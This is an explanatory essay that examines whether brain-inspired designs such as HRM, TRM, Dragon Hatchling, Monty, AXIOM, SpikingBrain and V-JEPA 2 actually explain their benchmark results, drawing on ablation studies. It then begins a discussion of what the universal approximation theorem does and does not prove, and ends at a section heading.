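In June 2025, results from a small network seemed to show that copying the brain's organisation could make up for a lack of data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that their 27-million-parameter model (HRM) learned hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples and beat much larger language models. They released the code, and other researchers soon began replacing parts of the model to find out which ones mattered. HRM is therefore probably the best-controlled test so far of whether a brain-like design helps a network reason.

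### Two modules at different speeds

Wang and colleagues based HRM on three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas. These areas also run at different speeds, which show up as slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100). Feedback connections let the brain refine its first interpretation, though this takes extra time.

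HRM has a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast module, meant for detailed work. Its resemblance to the brain doesn't go much further. Each module is a four-layer transformer that learns by gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues note that neither corresponds to a particular brain rhythm.

HRM solves a Sudoku like this:

1. The puzzle enters as 81 symbols, one per square, and the network turns each into a list of numbers.
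2. The fast module updates its state twice. Each update uses the puzzle, the fast module's previous state and the slow module's state, which stays the same for now.
3. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result. This gives the fast module something new to work from.
4. Steps 2 and 3 happen once more, which makes four fast updates and two slow ones.
5. An output layer reads the slow state and fills in the whole grid.
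6. Another output estimates the value of halting now and the value of continuing. If halting is worth 0.6 and continuing 0.8, both states go back to step 2, and HRM produces a new grid.

The value of halting estimates the chance that the current grid is correct. HRM can run this outer loop up to 16 times. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that HRM halts early only during training, to save time, and always completes all 16 rounds in a test.

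During training, the program compares the grid with the correct solution after every round and adjusts the weights. Backpropagating through all the updates would require a record of every earlier state. HRM instead backpropagates through only the last update of each module and treats everything before it as fixed. This shortcut, the one-step gradient, is mathematically justified if the network's state has settled. Wang and colleagues also considered it more biologically plausible, since a brain is unlikely to keep a record of every earlier state.

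### What HRM seemed to achieve

HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. Both language models scored zero on the other tests, which were solving very hard Sudokus and finding the shortest path through 30-by-30 mazes.

The paper's abstract claims nearly perfect results on Sudokus and mazes from 1,000 training examples. But with 1,000 examples, HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudokus and 74.5% of the mazes, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau. The nearly perfect Sudoku results came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. Even with the set of 1,000 Sudokus, the program shuffled each one 1,000 times in ways that kept it valid, so HRM trained on about a million.

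Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with recordings from the mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity spreads over:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

If activity varies equally in three directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 10²/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction. In the trained HRM, the ratio was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. An untrained HRM showed no such difference, so it must have come from training. Higher areas of the mouse cortex also have larger ratios than lower ones.

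The resemblance is real, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that HRM solves puzzles because its slow module has more varied activity. To find out what made HRM work, researchers had to change the model and measure the effect.

### Replacing the parts

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported such experiments in August 2025. ARC Prize first tested HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. HRM scored 32%, compared with the roughly 41% claimed on the public tasks. Chance alone typically moves a score on 100 tasks by almost 5 points, and the two sets may not be equally hard. ARC Prize called 32% impressive for such a small model, and said a model that had merely been fitted to the public tasks might have dropped to 10% or less. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

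ARC Prize then changed one part at a time, using the public tasks:

- Hierarchy. A plain transformer of equal size, put in place of the two modules, came within about 5 points of HRM. Nobody had tuned the transformer's settings, and HRM did more computation. When neither model refined its answer, they did equally well.
- Refinement. Going round the outer loop a second time added 13 points. Allowing eight rounds doubled the score.
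- Training tasks. HRM normally trained on examples from 960 tasks. When it trained only on examples from the 400 tasks in the test, it still scored 31%.
- Altered copies. HRM trained on up to 1,000 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of each task, but 300 did almost as well.

The missing outer loop probably explains most of the low score of the transformer that Wang and colleagues compared with HRM. The transformer was the same size as HRM but scored only 21% on ARC-AGI-1, which had made the hierarchy look important. But they had changed the halting mechanism along with the architecture, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. In ARC Prize's tests, HRM itself scored about 19% when it made no refinements.

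Refinement mattered more during training than during testing. A model trained with up to 16 rounds of refinement but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with a single round. The extra rounds probably taught the network to improve partly finished answers, which also made its first attempt better.

### A label in place of examples

When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the test grid and a puzzle identifier, a label indicating which task the grid belongs to and how the program has altered it. It does not receive the puzzle's example pairs.

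In the gravity puzzle, for example, HRM learns to turn each "before" grid into its "after" given only the grid and its label. As in Vakde's small transformer, a list of numbers attached to the label comes to represent the rule. In the test, HRM applies what it has learned to a new grid with the same label. It is never given the test answers.

HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on, so even with three clear examples of a new puzzle, it has to train again before it can answer. ARC Prize classes HRM as a form of test-time training because most of its score comes from fitting the network to the tasks in the test. ARC Prize guesses that if HRM trained on each task separately, it would score about 21%, the same as an earlier method that works that way.

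HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried showing the model the examples instead. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but labels did much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments. If the developers are right, the limit comes from a choice about training data and could be removed, but the published scores come from the version with labels.

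### A smaller model without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, objected that the biological arguments made it hard to tell why HRM was designed as it was. *Less is More* offers a simpler interpretation, in which HRM's slow state is the current answer and its fast state is the working behind it. A model with only the slow state would have no record of how it reached its answer, while the fast state alone would have to hold the answer as well as the working.

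The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network for both jobs. It updates the working six times and then the answer once, and does this three times in each round of the outer loop. Backpropagation runs through all of the last pass, instead of only the final updates. TRM has 5 to 7 million parameters, depending on the task, yet it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, against HRM's 40.3% and 5.0% on the same public sets. The TRM paper won first place for papers in *ARC Prize 2025*.

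The table gives the percentage of hard Sudokus solved after single changes to TRM.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM as published | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for working and answer | 82.4 |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |
| HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5 |

TRM performed worse when given separate networks, as in HRM. Using HRM's one-step gradient hurt performance far more, lowering its score by 31 points, even though Wang and colleagues had defended that part of the training as more like the brain. The mathematical justification for the one-step gradient holds only if the states have settled, and Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM makes too few updates for that to happen.

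Whether TRM has dropped the hierarchy depends on what "hierarchy" means. TRM has no separate planner, but it still updates its answer less often than its intermediate reasoning. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) describes it as having a two-level hierarchy of states. The ablations are evidence against using separate modules, but they also suggest that keeping two states helps.

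TRM is no closer to a general problem solver than HRM. It also needs a label for each ARC puzzle, and the version that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes. Current language models do far better on ARC-AGI-2, so these networks are useful here mainly because they are small enough to retrain many times with one part changed.

### Does the model refine or guess?

Studies from 2026 agree that HRM is effective on Sudoku because it goes over a puzzle repeatedly. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained four other networks of similar size on the same data. A transformer that updated a single state 16 times solved 51.4% of the test Sudokus, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer that made one pass solved at most 0.4%. Rodrigues and Kang used the test puzzles to pick the best saved version of each network, which inflates the scores a little but can't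 explain a gap of 51 points.

Rodrigues and Kang also altered HRM's states while it was working. On Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Erasing it at the last step lowered the share of correct squares by 26 points, while erasing the fast state at any one step made almost no difference. In mazes, the fast state carried the route for most of the process. When they replaced it with the fast state from another maze, the share of valid paths dropped by 43 to 56 points, but replacing the slow state did little until the last step. So training gives the modules different jobs on different tasks, rather than fixed roles as planner and worker.

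Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM gradually refines a solution. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, disagree. They tracked HRM's error on individual Sudokus and found that it usually stayed level for many rounds, then dropped abruptly to zero. On other puzzles, HRM settled on a wrong answer and stayed there. It could even fail a Sudoku with a single empty square, apparently because its training had included only very hard puzzles. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this.

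If HRM is guessing, more guesses should help. Ren and Liu gave it each Sudoku in several versions with the digits relabelled, and also ran ten snapshots of the network from different points in training. They then took a vote among the runs that halted. These changes, combined with training on the partly solved puzzles, raised accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much of the evidence for gradual refinement comes from averages. Suppose HRM solves ten Sudokus, one in each of ten rounds, and each in a sudden jump. The average score rises by 10 points a round, even though no single answer improved gradually. Ren and Liu found this contrast between averages and individual puzzles in their own data. Their description seems better for hard Sudokus. Mazes follow a different pattern. Rodrigues and Kang found that the share of valid paths rose from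 24.7% to 88.7% in one update and changed little after that.

"Guessing" is still a harsh word for what HRM does. A solver that gets stuck and does better after a fresh start may be reasoning, but badly, and people often benefit from a fresh start too. The sudden jumps do show that HRM isn't following a plan step by step, though the name of its slow module might suggest that it is.

### Do different speeds help?

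In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) compared separate and shared modules with the same total number of parameters. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting a grid that changes by fixed rules. The two did almost equally well on arithmetic. How the network was trained mattered more, including how far back the error was propagated.

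The arithmetic puzzles also tested generalisation. The network received some numbers and a result and had to supply the missing operations. Given 2, 3, 4 and a result of 20, for example, it could add 2 and 3, then multiply by 4. The training puzzles had results no higher than 101. HRM solved 92.0% of new problems in that range but only 13.8% of those with results from 102 to 201. TRM fell from 98.8% to 36.2%. The team's own model, with 13.6 million parameters and shared modules, fell from 96.3% to 71.2%. Repeating a calculation doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a general method.

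Shakhvalieva and colleagues disagree with Jolicoeur-Martineau about how far back to propagate errors. Propagating them through the whole last pass worked best for TRM, but in the arithmetic test, an intermediate distance gave the best results outside the training range. The best distance may depend on the task and the network, so there is little reason to treat either result as a general rule.

They also found that a transformer without repeated updates scored 33.5% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.3% for HRM. That gap is much smaller than the one ARC Prize found when it removed HRM's refinement. The two teams trained their networks differently, so better training may replace some of the benefit of refinement on ARC. On Sudoku and mazes, the networks that refined their answers did far better.

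The best evidence in favour of different speeds comes from Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, published in November. Their model, STRM, has one network and one state, but some parts of the state change faster than others. Each number in it follows this rule:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

The rate a ranges from 1 for the fastest numbers to 1/49 for the slowest. If the old value is 0 and the network keeps producing 1, a number with a rate of 1 reaches 1 after one update. A number with a rate of 1/49 reaches only about 0.02 after one update and about 0.35 after 21. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers.

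With every rate set to 1, STRM solved over 99% of its training Sudokus but only 55.0% of new ones. A single slower rate for all the numbers prevented most of this memorising and raised the score on new puzzles to 81.9%, and a range of rates raised it to 91.2%. The benefit of slower changes also helps to explain why TRM did so much worse with one ordinary state, without its slowly changing answer. But in HRM a second state made no visible difference on Sudoku, perhaps because the one-step gradient limited HRM more.

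The table gives each model's published scores, in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 13.6 million | 98.4 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 11.7 |
| STRM | 5–7 million | 91.2 | 94.2 | 50.0 | 8.3 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the teams trained their models differently. For example, Glass and colleagues corrected a fault in the maze training data, after which TRM also reached 94.5%.

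### Is a loop a biological feature?

Repeated refinement made a large difference to HRM's performance, but its separate planning module made hardly any. Wang and colleagues could reply that the brain inspired the refinement too. Recurrent connections were one of their three starting points, and they linked the repeated corrections in training to brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs.

This is a fair account of where they got the idea, but it doesn't show that resemblance to a brain made the idea work. Almost every computer program contains loops, and engineers had already built the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and can learn when to stop. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) places HRM and its successors in that line, and ARC Prize also notes the similarity. HRM's loop is also not very brain-like in its details, since no brain receives the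 full correct answer up to 16 times while it works on a single puzzle. The plain transformer that nearly matched HRM in ARC Prize's test used this same loop but took nothing else from the cortex.

They could also object that ARC is a poor test of a hierarchy, since they found that extra computation helps little on it. ARC puzzles usually need only a few transformations, while a hard Sudoku needs a long search. But using separate modules raised the Sudoku score only slightly in Shakhvalieva and colleagues' comparison, and lowered it by 5 points in Jolicoeur-Martineau's.

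STRM gives them a better argument, because it suggests that working at several speeds, another of their three ideas, can help after all. Glass and colleagues explain the benefit without biology, as a way to stop a small network from memorising its training puzzles. They also cite much older artificial networks that worked at several speeds. They tested mixing speeds only on Sudoku, so the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

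The largest gap in the evidence is that all these recursive models have fewer than 30 million parameters, and a hierarchy might become useful in a larger one. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers to TRM made it worse, probably because 1,000 puzzles were too few for a bigger network. *Mela* (2026) takes this as a reason to bring back a hierarchy based on neuroscience. To show that the hierarchy helps, a larger model with one would have to beat a plain loop with the same data, parameter count and computation.

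## What have other brain-inspired systems achieved?

HRM did well mostly because it repeatedly refined its answers, and its separate planning module contributed little. Other groups have borrowed different features of the brain, including synapses that change during use, the repeated columns of the cortex, electrical spikes and learning by prediction. Testing each system without its borrowed feature would show whether that feature explains its scores.

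### Dragon Hatchling and its changing synapses

The AI company Pathway published a language model design called Dragon Hatchling (BDH) in September 2025. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) call it "the missing link between the transformer and models of the brain" in *The Dragon Hatchling*. They borrowed three features from the brain: neurons that interact locally, activity that is sparse and never negative, and connections that strengthen while the network is running.

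The changing connections work by two rules. Let σ(i,j) be the strength of a temporary link from neuron i to neuron j:

signal passed to j = (activity of i) × σ(i,j)

increase in σ(i,j) = (activity of i) × (activity of j just afterwards)

The second rule is Hebb's idea that connections grow stronger with use. Suppose neuron i responds to "pound" and neuron j to "inflation", and the link between them starts at zero. In one sentence, i has an activity of 0.8 and j then has an activity of 0.5, so the link rises to 0.4. If "pound" comes up again and i's activity is 1, it passes 0.4 to j, even though "inflation" hasn't been mentioned again.

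These links store what the model has learned from the current text, so they are a form of in-context learning. Ordinary backpropagation trains the separate, permanent weights. Kosowski and colleagues compare the temporary links to changes in the brain that last for minutes, but they don't explain how a brain, or their model, would turn such changes into lasting knowledge.

The version they trained, BDH-GPU, drops most of the local wiring. A network with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, which could form more than a billion pairs. BDH-GPU compresses the activity of all its neurons into 256 numbers and sends those to every neuron, instead of linking pairs. This made training 100 to 100,000 times cheaper and faster than designs that need ordinary processors. Kosowski and colleagues prove that any such network is equivalent to some network with neuron-to-neuron wiring, apart from where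 it rescales its activity, but this does not show that local wiring helps.

The network's activity was still sparse, with typically only about 5% of neurons active at once, although nothing in the training penalised activity. In one test, the network read an invented eight-letter word eight times in a row. In its second layer, 4% to 7.5% of neurons were active while it memorised the word, but only about 2.5% were active once the word was predictable.

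Some temporary links also seem to have a readable meaning. In a network trained on debates from the European Parliament, one link strengthened when a currency was mentioned, in French as well as English. Kosowski and colleagues tested it on 50 new sentences about currencies and 50 about other European politics. If you pick one sentence from each group, the currency sentence gives the higher value about 95% of the time. They found this link by searching for one that separated such sentences, so the result doesn't show that most links are this easy to read.

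### Did the biology help Dragon Hatchling?

At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, BDH-GPU predicted text and translated about as well as transformers built like OpenAI's GPT-2, given the same data. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this comparison is weak evidence of how BDH-GPU would perform against current language models.

SlayerLab's *BDH vs Linear-Attention Baselines*, a small outside check, trained BDH-GPU and four other designs on translated parliamentary text at three sizes. It measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next character a higher probability. At 25 million parameters, BDH had a loss of 2.60, compared with 3.24 for the best of the other designs, so BDH gave the correct character almost twice the probability on geometric average. But at 100 million parameters BDH's loss rose to 2.74, and none of the other designs improved with size either. All the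 networks trained for only 4,000 steps, so the larger ones were probably undertrained. The check supports the claim that BDH learns quickly, but it can't confirm that BDH keeps improving as it grows.

None of this shows which part of BDH is responsible, because BDH differs from a GPT-2-style transformer in several ways at once. It keeps its activity positive, stores context in a state of fixed size, and uses the same weights in every layer. Alex Knowledge Base's *The Dragon Hatchling* (2026), a personal research wiki, records that readers on Hugging Face and Reddit asked for experiments that would separate the effects of these parts.

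Kosowski and colleagues tried making the training more brain-like. Ordinary training sends errors back through the memory to earlier words, which a brain probably can't do. Without that step, the network could still produce language but no longer matched concepts between languages. Its loss on English text in translation tasks was between 0.75 and 1.05, worse than the score of about 0.65 expected from a model that ignored the foreign sentence. The network therefore no longer benefited from having a sentence to translate. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and had not tuned the design for this kind of training.

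Synapse-like memory didn't prevent catastrophic forgetting either. When a network trained to translate between English and Spanish was trained further on French, its loss when translating into Spanish rose from 0.35 to 2.57. Kosowski and colleagues then joined two networks, one retrained on French and the other on Portuguese, by placing their neurons side by side. The joined network translated all three languages into English nearly as well as the specialist networks did. When translating from English, it mixed Spanish, French and Portuguese, but a little more training on all the languages fixed this.

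### BDH-CQ on the grid puzzles

Pathway's next system, BDH-CQ, solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe the underlying design as "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". It has 150 million parameters and works in two stages, which the gravity puzzle can illustrate:

1. The model reads the "before" and "after" grids one pair at a time. Each pair changes its memory, while its weights stay fixed. After the last pair, the memory should represent the rule that coloured cells fall until something blocks them.
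2. The model reads the test grid and goes over it repeatedly in an internal workspace, consulting the memory each time. It then produces up to two candidate answers, and the puzzle counts as solved if either is right.

Unlike HRM and TRM, BDH-CQ can attempt a puzzle without first training on that puzzle's examples. It also doesn't write out a chain of thought.

It solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or 29.5%. HRM and TRM scored over 40% on that set, partly because they were trained on the examples. According to TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT*, the current frontier models Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 97% to 98%.

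Pathway's main claim is that its system costs little to run. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that each puzzle takes 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, which comes to $0.0007 per puzzle. The cheapest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores 34.2% and costs about 11 times as much, while the two top-scoring models cost $0.50 to $0.60 per puzzle.

There are several reasons to treat the cost claim with caution:

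- A later section of the same paper puts the standard setting at $0.00265 per puzzle, for the same 118 solved. At that cost Luna would be about three times as expensive, not 11.
- The figure for BDH-CQ is the rent on a chip, while the figure for Luna is the price OpenAI charges its customers.
- Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* (2026) acknowledges that BDH-CQ is specialised for visual puzzles of this kind, while the commercial models are general-purpose.
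- Vakde's small transformer, which makes no claim to resemble a brain, scored higher at about $0.0017 per puzzle, including all of its training. Unlike BDH-CQ, though, it trained on the puzzles' examples.

Pathway's score of 29.5% is also less reliable than a certified one, because it comes from public puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* reports the best scores only on hidden puzzles, because developers can fit a system to public ones without meaning to. ARC Prize (2025) set up a programme to certify results on its hidden puzzles. Two people from outside Pathway, one at Bielik AI and one at New York University, ran the system and got the same score, but they are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's weights. *Reasoning for a tenth of a cent* (2026) reports that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer and an investor in Pathway, also replicated the result. The system very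 probably does score 29.5%, but nobody independent of Pathway has checked how it was trained.

### What BDH-CQ learns from its examples

Engdahl and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of where their model fails. They built new puzzles after freezing the model's weights, and made them harder in one respect at a time.

BDH-CQ could apply some rules to larger cases than its examples showed. After seeing lines extended by one to three cells, it extended them by up to eight without a mistake. But it got worse at sorting bars by height as the number of bars grew. The examples had two to four bars, and the model got almost everything right with five. It solved 29 of 36 test grids with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. In a repeat of the eight-bar test, it solved none of the 24. When one of the examples had eight bars, it solved 13, whereas a person who had understood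 "put them in order" wouldn't need an eight-bar example.

Rules that depend on context were also hard for BDH-CQ. In one set of puzzles, a marker in the corner shows which of two rules to apply. BDH-CQ solved all 40 puzzles in which both markers meant the same rule, but only 57% of those in which they meant different rules. ARC-AGI-2, which Pathway has named as the next target, relies heavily on such rules.

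BDH-CQ solved 80% to 100% of the gravity puzzles written by people, but only 2.9% of those written by GPT-5.6. Bad puzzles may explain part of the gap, since at least one machine-written puzzle contradicted its own examples. In a more controlled set, BDH-CQ solved 80% of puzzles in which one object rested on another and 27.5% of those with a stack of eight.

The model also applies rules inconsistently. On ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles with three test grids each, it solved all three grids in 95 of 160 puzzles and only one or two in another 52. If it had worked out the rule, it should usually have solved all three. Its training data also included ConceptARC puzzles, so these failures are more informative than the successes.

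The paper doesn't show whether the features taken from the brain matter, because Engdahl and colleagues didn't test the system without any of them. Other researchers can't run that test either, because the exact rules for updating the memory are a trade secret. Engdahl and colleagues varied only the amount of repeated processing. More of it raised the score from 21% to 29.5%, much as extra rounds of refinement helped HRM.

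### Monty, which learns objects by moving

Dragon Hatchling is still deep learning, but Monty, developed by the Thousand Brains Project, abandons most of it. The project grew out of the work of Jeff Hawkins, who thinks that the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns (the "thousand brains"), each of which learns complete models of objects.

Each of Monty's learning modules corresponds to a column. It receives input from a small patch of an object, together with the patch's position, and stores what it senses at each point in a map of that object. To recognise something, it does the following:

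1. It senses one patch, such as a curved edge, and lists every object and orientation that could have such an edge.
2. It moves the sensor and predicts what each candidate should have at the new position.
3. It drops the candidates that predicted wrongly, then moves again.

If every touch ruled out half of the candidates, seven touches would be enough to identify one object out of 77, ignoring its orientation. Several modules that touch different places can also compare their lists of candidates, which Monty's developers call voting. Monty learns a new object by storing a new map, so there are no shared weights to overwrite.

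The project's first full evaluation, in July 2025, tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects, such as mugs and tools. Monty recognised objects from new angles, and it learned them one after another with far less forgetting than a vision transformer. The developers also varied the features they had borrowed from the brain. Monty needed fewer movements to recognise an object when several modules voted and when it used its own models of the objects to choose its next movement. This is better evidence for the borrowed features than Pathway has offered, but it covers only how quickly Monty recognises rigid objects. Hawkins hopes that maps of objects can be extended to language or mathematics, but this is untested.

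### AXIOM and active inference

AXIOM, released in 2025 by the company VERSES, borrows from a theory of the brain called active inference. According to this theory, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, a brain keeps a model of the world and chooses actions that should bring about preferred outcomes or reduce its uncertainty. In a simplified form, AXIOM rates each possible plan like this:

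value of a plan = expected reward + expected information

AXIOM scores each plan by adding its expected reward to the value of what AXIOM would learn from it. For example, if AXIOM would learn nothing from a plan with an expected reward of 2, that plan scores 2. If another plan has an expected reward of 1.5 and would also show what an unfamiliar object does, and that information is valued at 1, it scores 2.5, so AXIOM tries it.

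AXIOM also starts by assuming that the world is made of objects that move in simple ways and affect each other when they come close. It learns without gradient descent, splitting the screen into objects and describing each one's motion with short linear rules. If a ball that has been moving right bounces off a wall, no existing rule fits, so AXIOM adds a new one after a single event. From time to time it merges rules that predict the same thing. If red balls and blue balls bounce alike, one rule can cover both, including a blue ball in a position where AXIOM has only seen red ones.

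VERSES tested AXIOM on ten simple arcade-style games, allowing only 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM generally matched or beat two strong deep learning systems, DreamerV3 and BBF, and used far fewer parameters. But VERSES designed the games itself, with plain coloured shapes that are much easier to separate into objects than a photograph of a crowded kitchen would be.

AXIOM's developers tested versions without the merging step and without the information term, but they didn't test one without the assumption about objects. That assumption probably accounts for much of AXIOM's speed. It resembles human infants' innate grasp of objects, and it gave AXIOM knowledge about these games that the two deep learning systems had to learn from scratch.

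### SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain, a pair of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses spikes, which deep learning left out. It turns each unit's activity into a whole number of spikes. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an activity of 1.6 becomes three spikes and an activity of 0.2 becomes none. In the 2025 report on the models, about 69% of the values were zero. A chip designed for spikes could skip the zeros and save energy, but ordinary graphics chips mostly can't.

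In the headline result, the 7-billion-parameter model began its answer to a 4-million-token input more than 100 times sooner than an ordinary transformer. The speedup came from replacing standard attention with kinds whose computation grows only roughly in proportion to the text's length, not from the spikes.

SpikingBrain's developers built it by converting Qwen2.5, a transformer from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been trained on trillions of tokens. After training on only 150 billion more, SpikingBrain did about as well as some open transformers of similar size on general tests. Most of its knowledge therefore came from an ordinary language model. Its developers claim that it is more efficient, but they don't claim that it is more intelligent.

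### V-JEPA 2 and learning by prediction

Yann LeCun has long argued that machines should learn as infants seem to, by watching the world and predicting what comes next. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while he was its chief AI scientist, is the largest test of that idea with published robot results. It borrows a function of the brain rather than its anatomy, and the network is a transformer.

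V-JEPA 2 learns from videos with parts hidden. A second network summarises each hidden part as a list of numbers, and V-JEPA 2 predicts that summary. It doesn't predict every pixel, because nobody could foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. It trained on more than 1 million hours of video, or about 114 years of non-stop viewing. So in this case, predicting the world didn't enable a system to learn from as little experience as a child does.

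The developers then trained a version on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that it could predict the results of actions. To move a cup, it works like this:

1. It receives a picture of the goal and turns the picture into a summary.
2. It imagines many short sequences of movements and predicts the summary each would lead to.
3. It chooses the sequence whose result comes closest to the goal, carries out the first movement, looks again and repeats the process.

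Meta tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The robots picked up a cup or a box and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, and did much better than Octo, a system trained to imitate demonstrations. They needed pictures of intermediate steps as well as the final goal, and their performance was sensitive to the camera's position.

A comparison with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts full images, gives some support to predicting summaries. V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, while Cosmos needed about 4 minutes. But the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting summaries.

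Later work by LeCun and his collaborators has mostly made such training simpler. A network that predicts its own summaries can make prediction trivial by giving everything the same summary. V-JEPA 2 avoids this with a set of engineering tricks. LeJEPA (November 2025) replaces them with one rule that forces the summaries to spread out evenly. LeWorldModel (2026) applies the same rule to small networks that plan in simulated control tasks, which are much simpler than tasks in a household.

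### How the systems compare

None of these systems has matched frontier models across a broad range of tasks. BDH-CQ, Monty and AXIOM have each been tested on one narrow kind of problem, and V-JEPA 2 on video and tabletop robotics. SpikingBrain and HRM-Text, a 1-billion-parameter language model from HRM's developers, have been tested more broadly. Sapient Intelligence (2026) reports that HRM-Text scored 60.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023.

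All of these systems are much smaller than frontier models or had much less funding, so their lower scores don't show that the borrowed features are useless. But there is little evidence that these features help, and the best of it comes from Monty.

| System | Taken from the brain | Tested on | Result | Did the borrowed feature do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Hatchling (2025) | Changing synapses, sparse positive activity | Text prediction and translation | About equal to GPT-2-style transformers | Not shown, since the designs differ in several ways |
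| BDH-CQ (2026) | Same design family | Public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 29.5%, against 97–98% for the best models, at far lower cost | Not tested; the update rules are secret |
| Monty (2025) | Cortical columns, learning through movement | 77 household objects in simulation | Much less forgetting than a vision transformer | Partly: voting and planned movement sped up recognition |
| AXIOM (2025) | Active inference, built-in idea of objects | Ten simple games made by its developers | Generally matched or beat DreamerV3 and BBF | Partly tested, but not the idea of objects |
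| SpikingBrain (2025) | Spikes | General language tests, very long texts | Near some open transformers of its size, over 100 times faster to start on 4 million tokens | No: the speed came from cheaper attention |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Learning by predicting the world | Video tests, robot arms moving objects | 65–80% success at picking and placing, well above Octo | Some support from Cosmos, but no controlled test |

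## Can it be proved that deep learning must succeed or must fail?

When a network fails a test, a larger or better-trained one might still pass, so experiments such as those on HRM can't settle what deep learning could ever do. Some people have tried to settle it in principle. Those who argue for success start from a theorem about what networks can compute, or from the fact that brains exist. Those who argue for failure claim that networks can't explain how people combine ideas, or that no machine could learn human behaviour from examples in a reasonable time.

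### What a network can express

The universal approximation theorem shows that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, meaning one without sudden jumps, to within any chosen margin of error everywhere in a limited range of inputs. The function f inside each unit can be almost anything except a polynomial, so ReLU qualifies.

With one input, it is easy to see why this works. Three ReLU units can make a tent:

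tent(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

The output is zero until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, then falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there, forming a tent shape. You can approximate any continuous curve as closely as you like by adding up many narrow tents of different heights.

The theorem doesn't limit how many units this takes, or how many examples a network would need to learn the curve. It also doesn't show that gradient descent will find the right weights, and it doesn't cover anything outside the chosen range. A network built from tents to trace the height of the tide in January would predict a height of zero for late February.

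The gap between expressing a function and learning it is clearest when every input is either on or off. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. Two inputs allow 16 functions, five allow about 4.3 billion, and ten allow about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

A network can express any of these functions if it has one hidden unit for each combination of inputs. Ten inputs would take 1,024 units, which is easy to build. With 300 inputs, this method would need more units than there are atoms in the observable universe.

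Learning is hard even for a network with ten binary inputs and one binary output. Suppose the network has seen the correct output for 1,000 of the 1,024 input combinations. The outputs for the other 24 can be filled in 2²⁴ ways, so about 16.8 million functions fit the data. For any combination the network hasn't seen, half of those functions give 1 and half give 0, so the data alone provide no reason to choose either answer.

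A learner can do better than guessing only if it has an inductive bias that suits the problem. If the real rule is that the output is on when at least five inputs are on, a bias toward simple rules will probably lead the learner to predict the unseen outputs correctly. If coin tosses determine the outputs, no learner can do better than guessing. Whether deep learning can reach general intelligence depends partly on how well its biases suit the world, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

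### The brain as an existence proof

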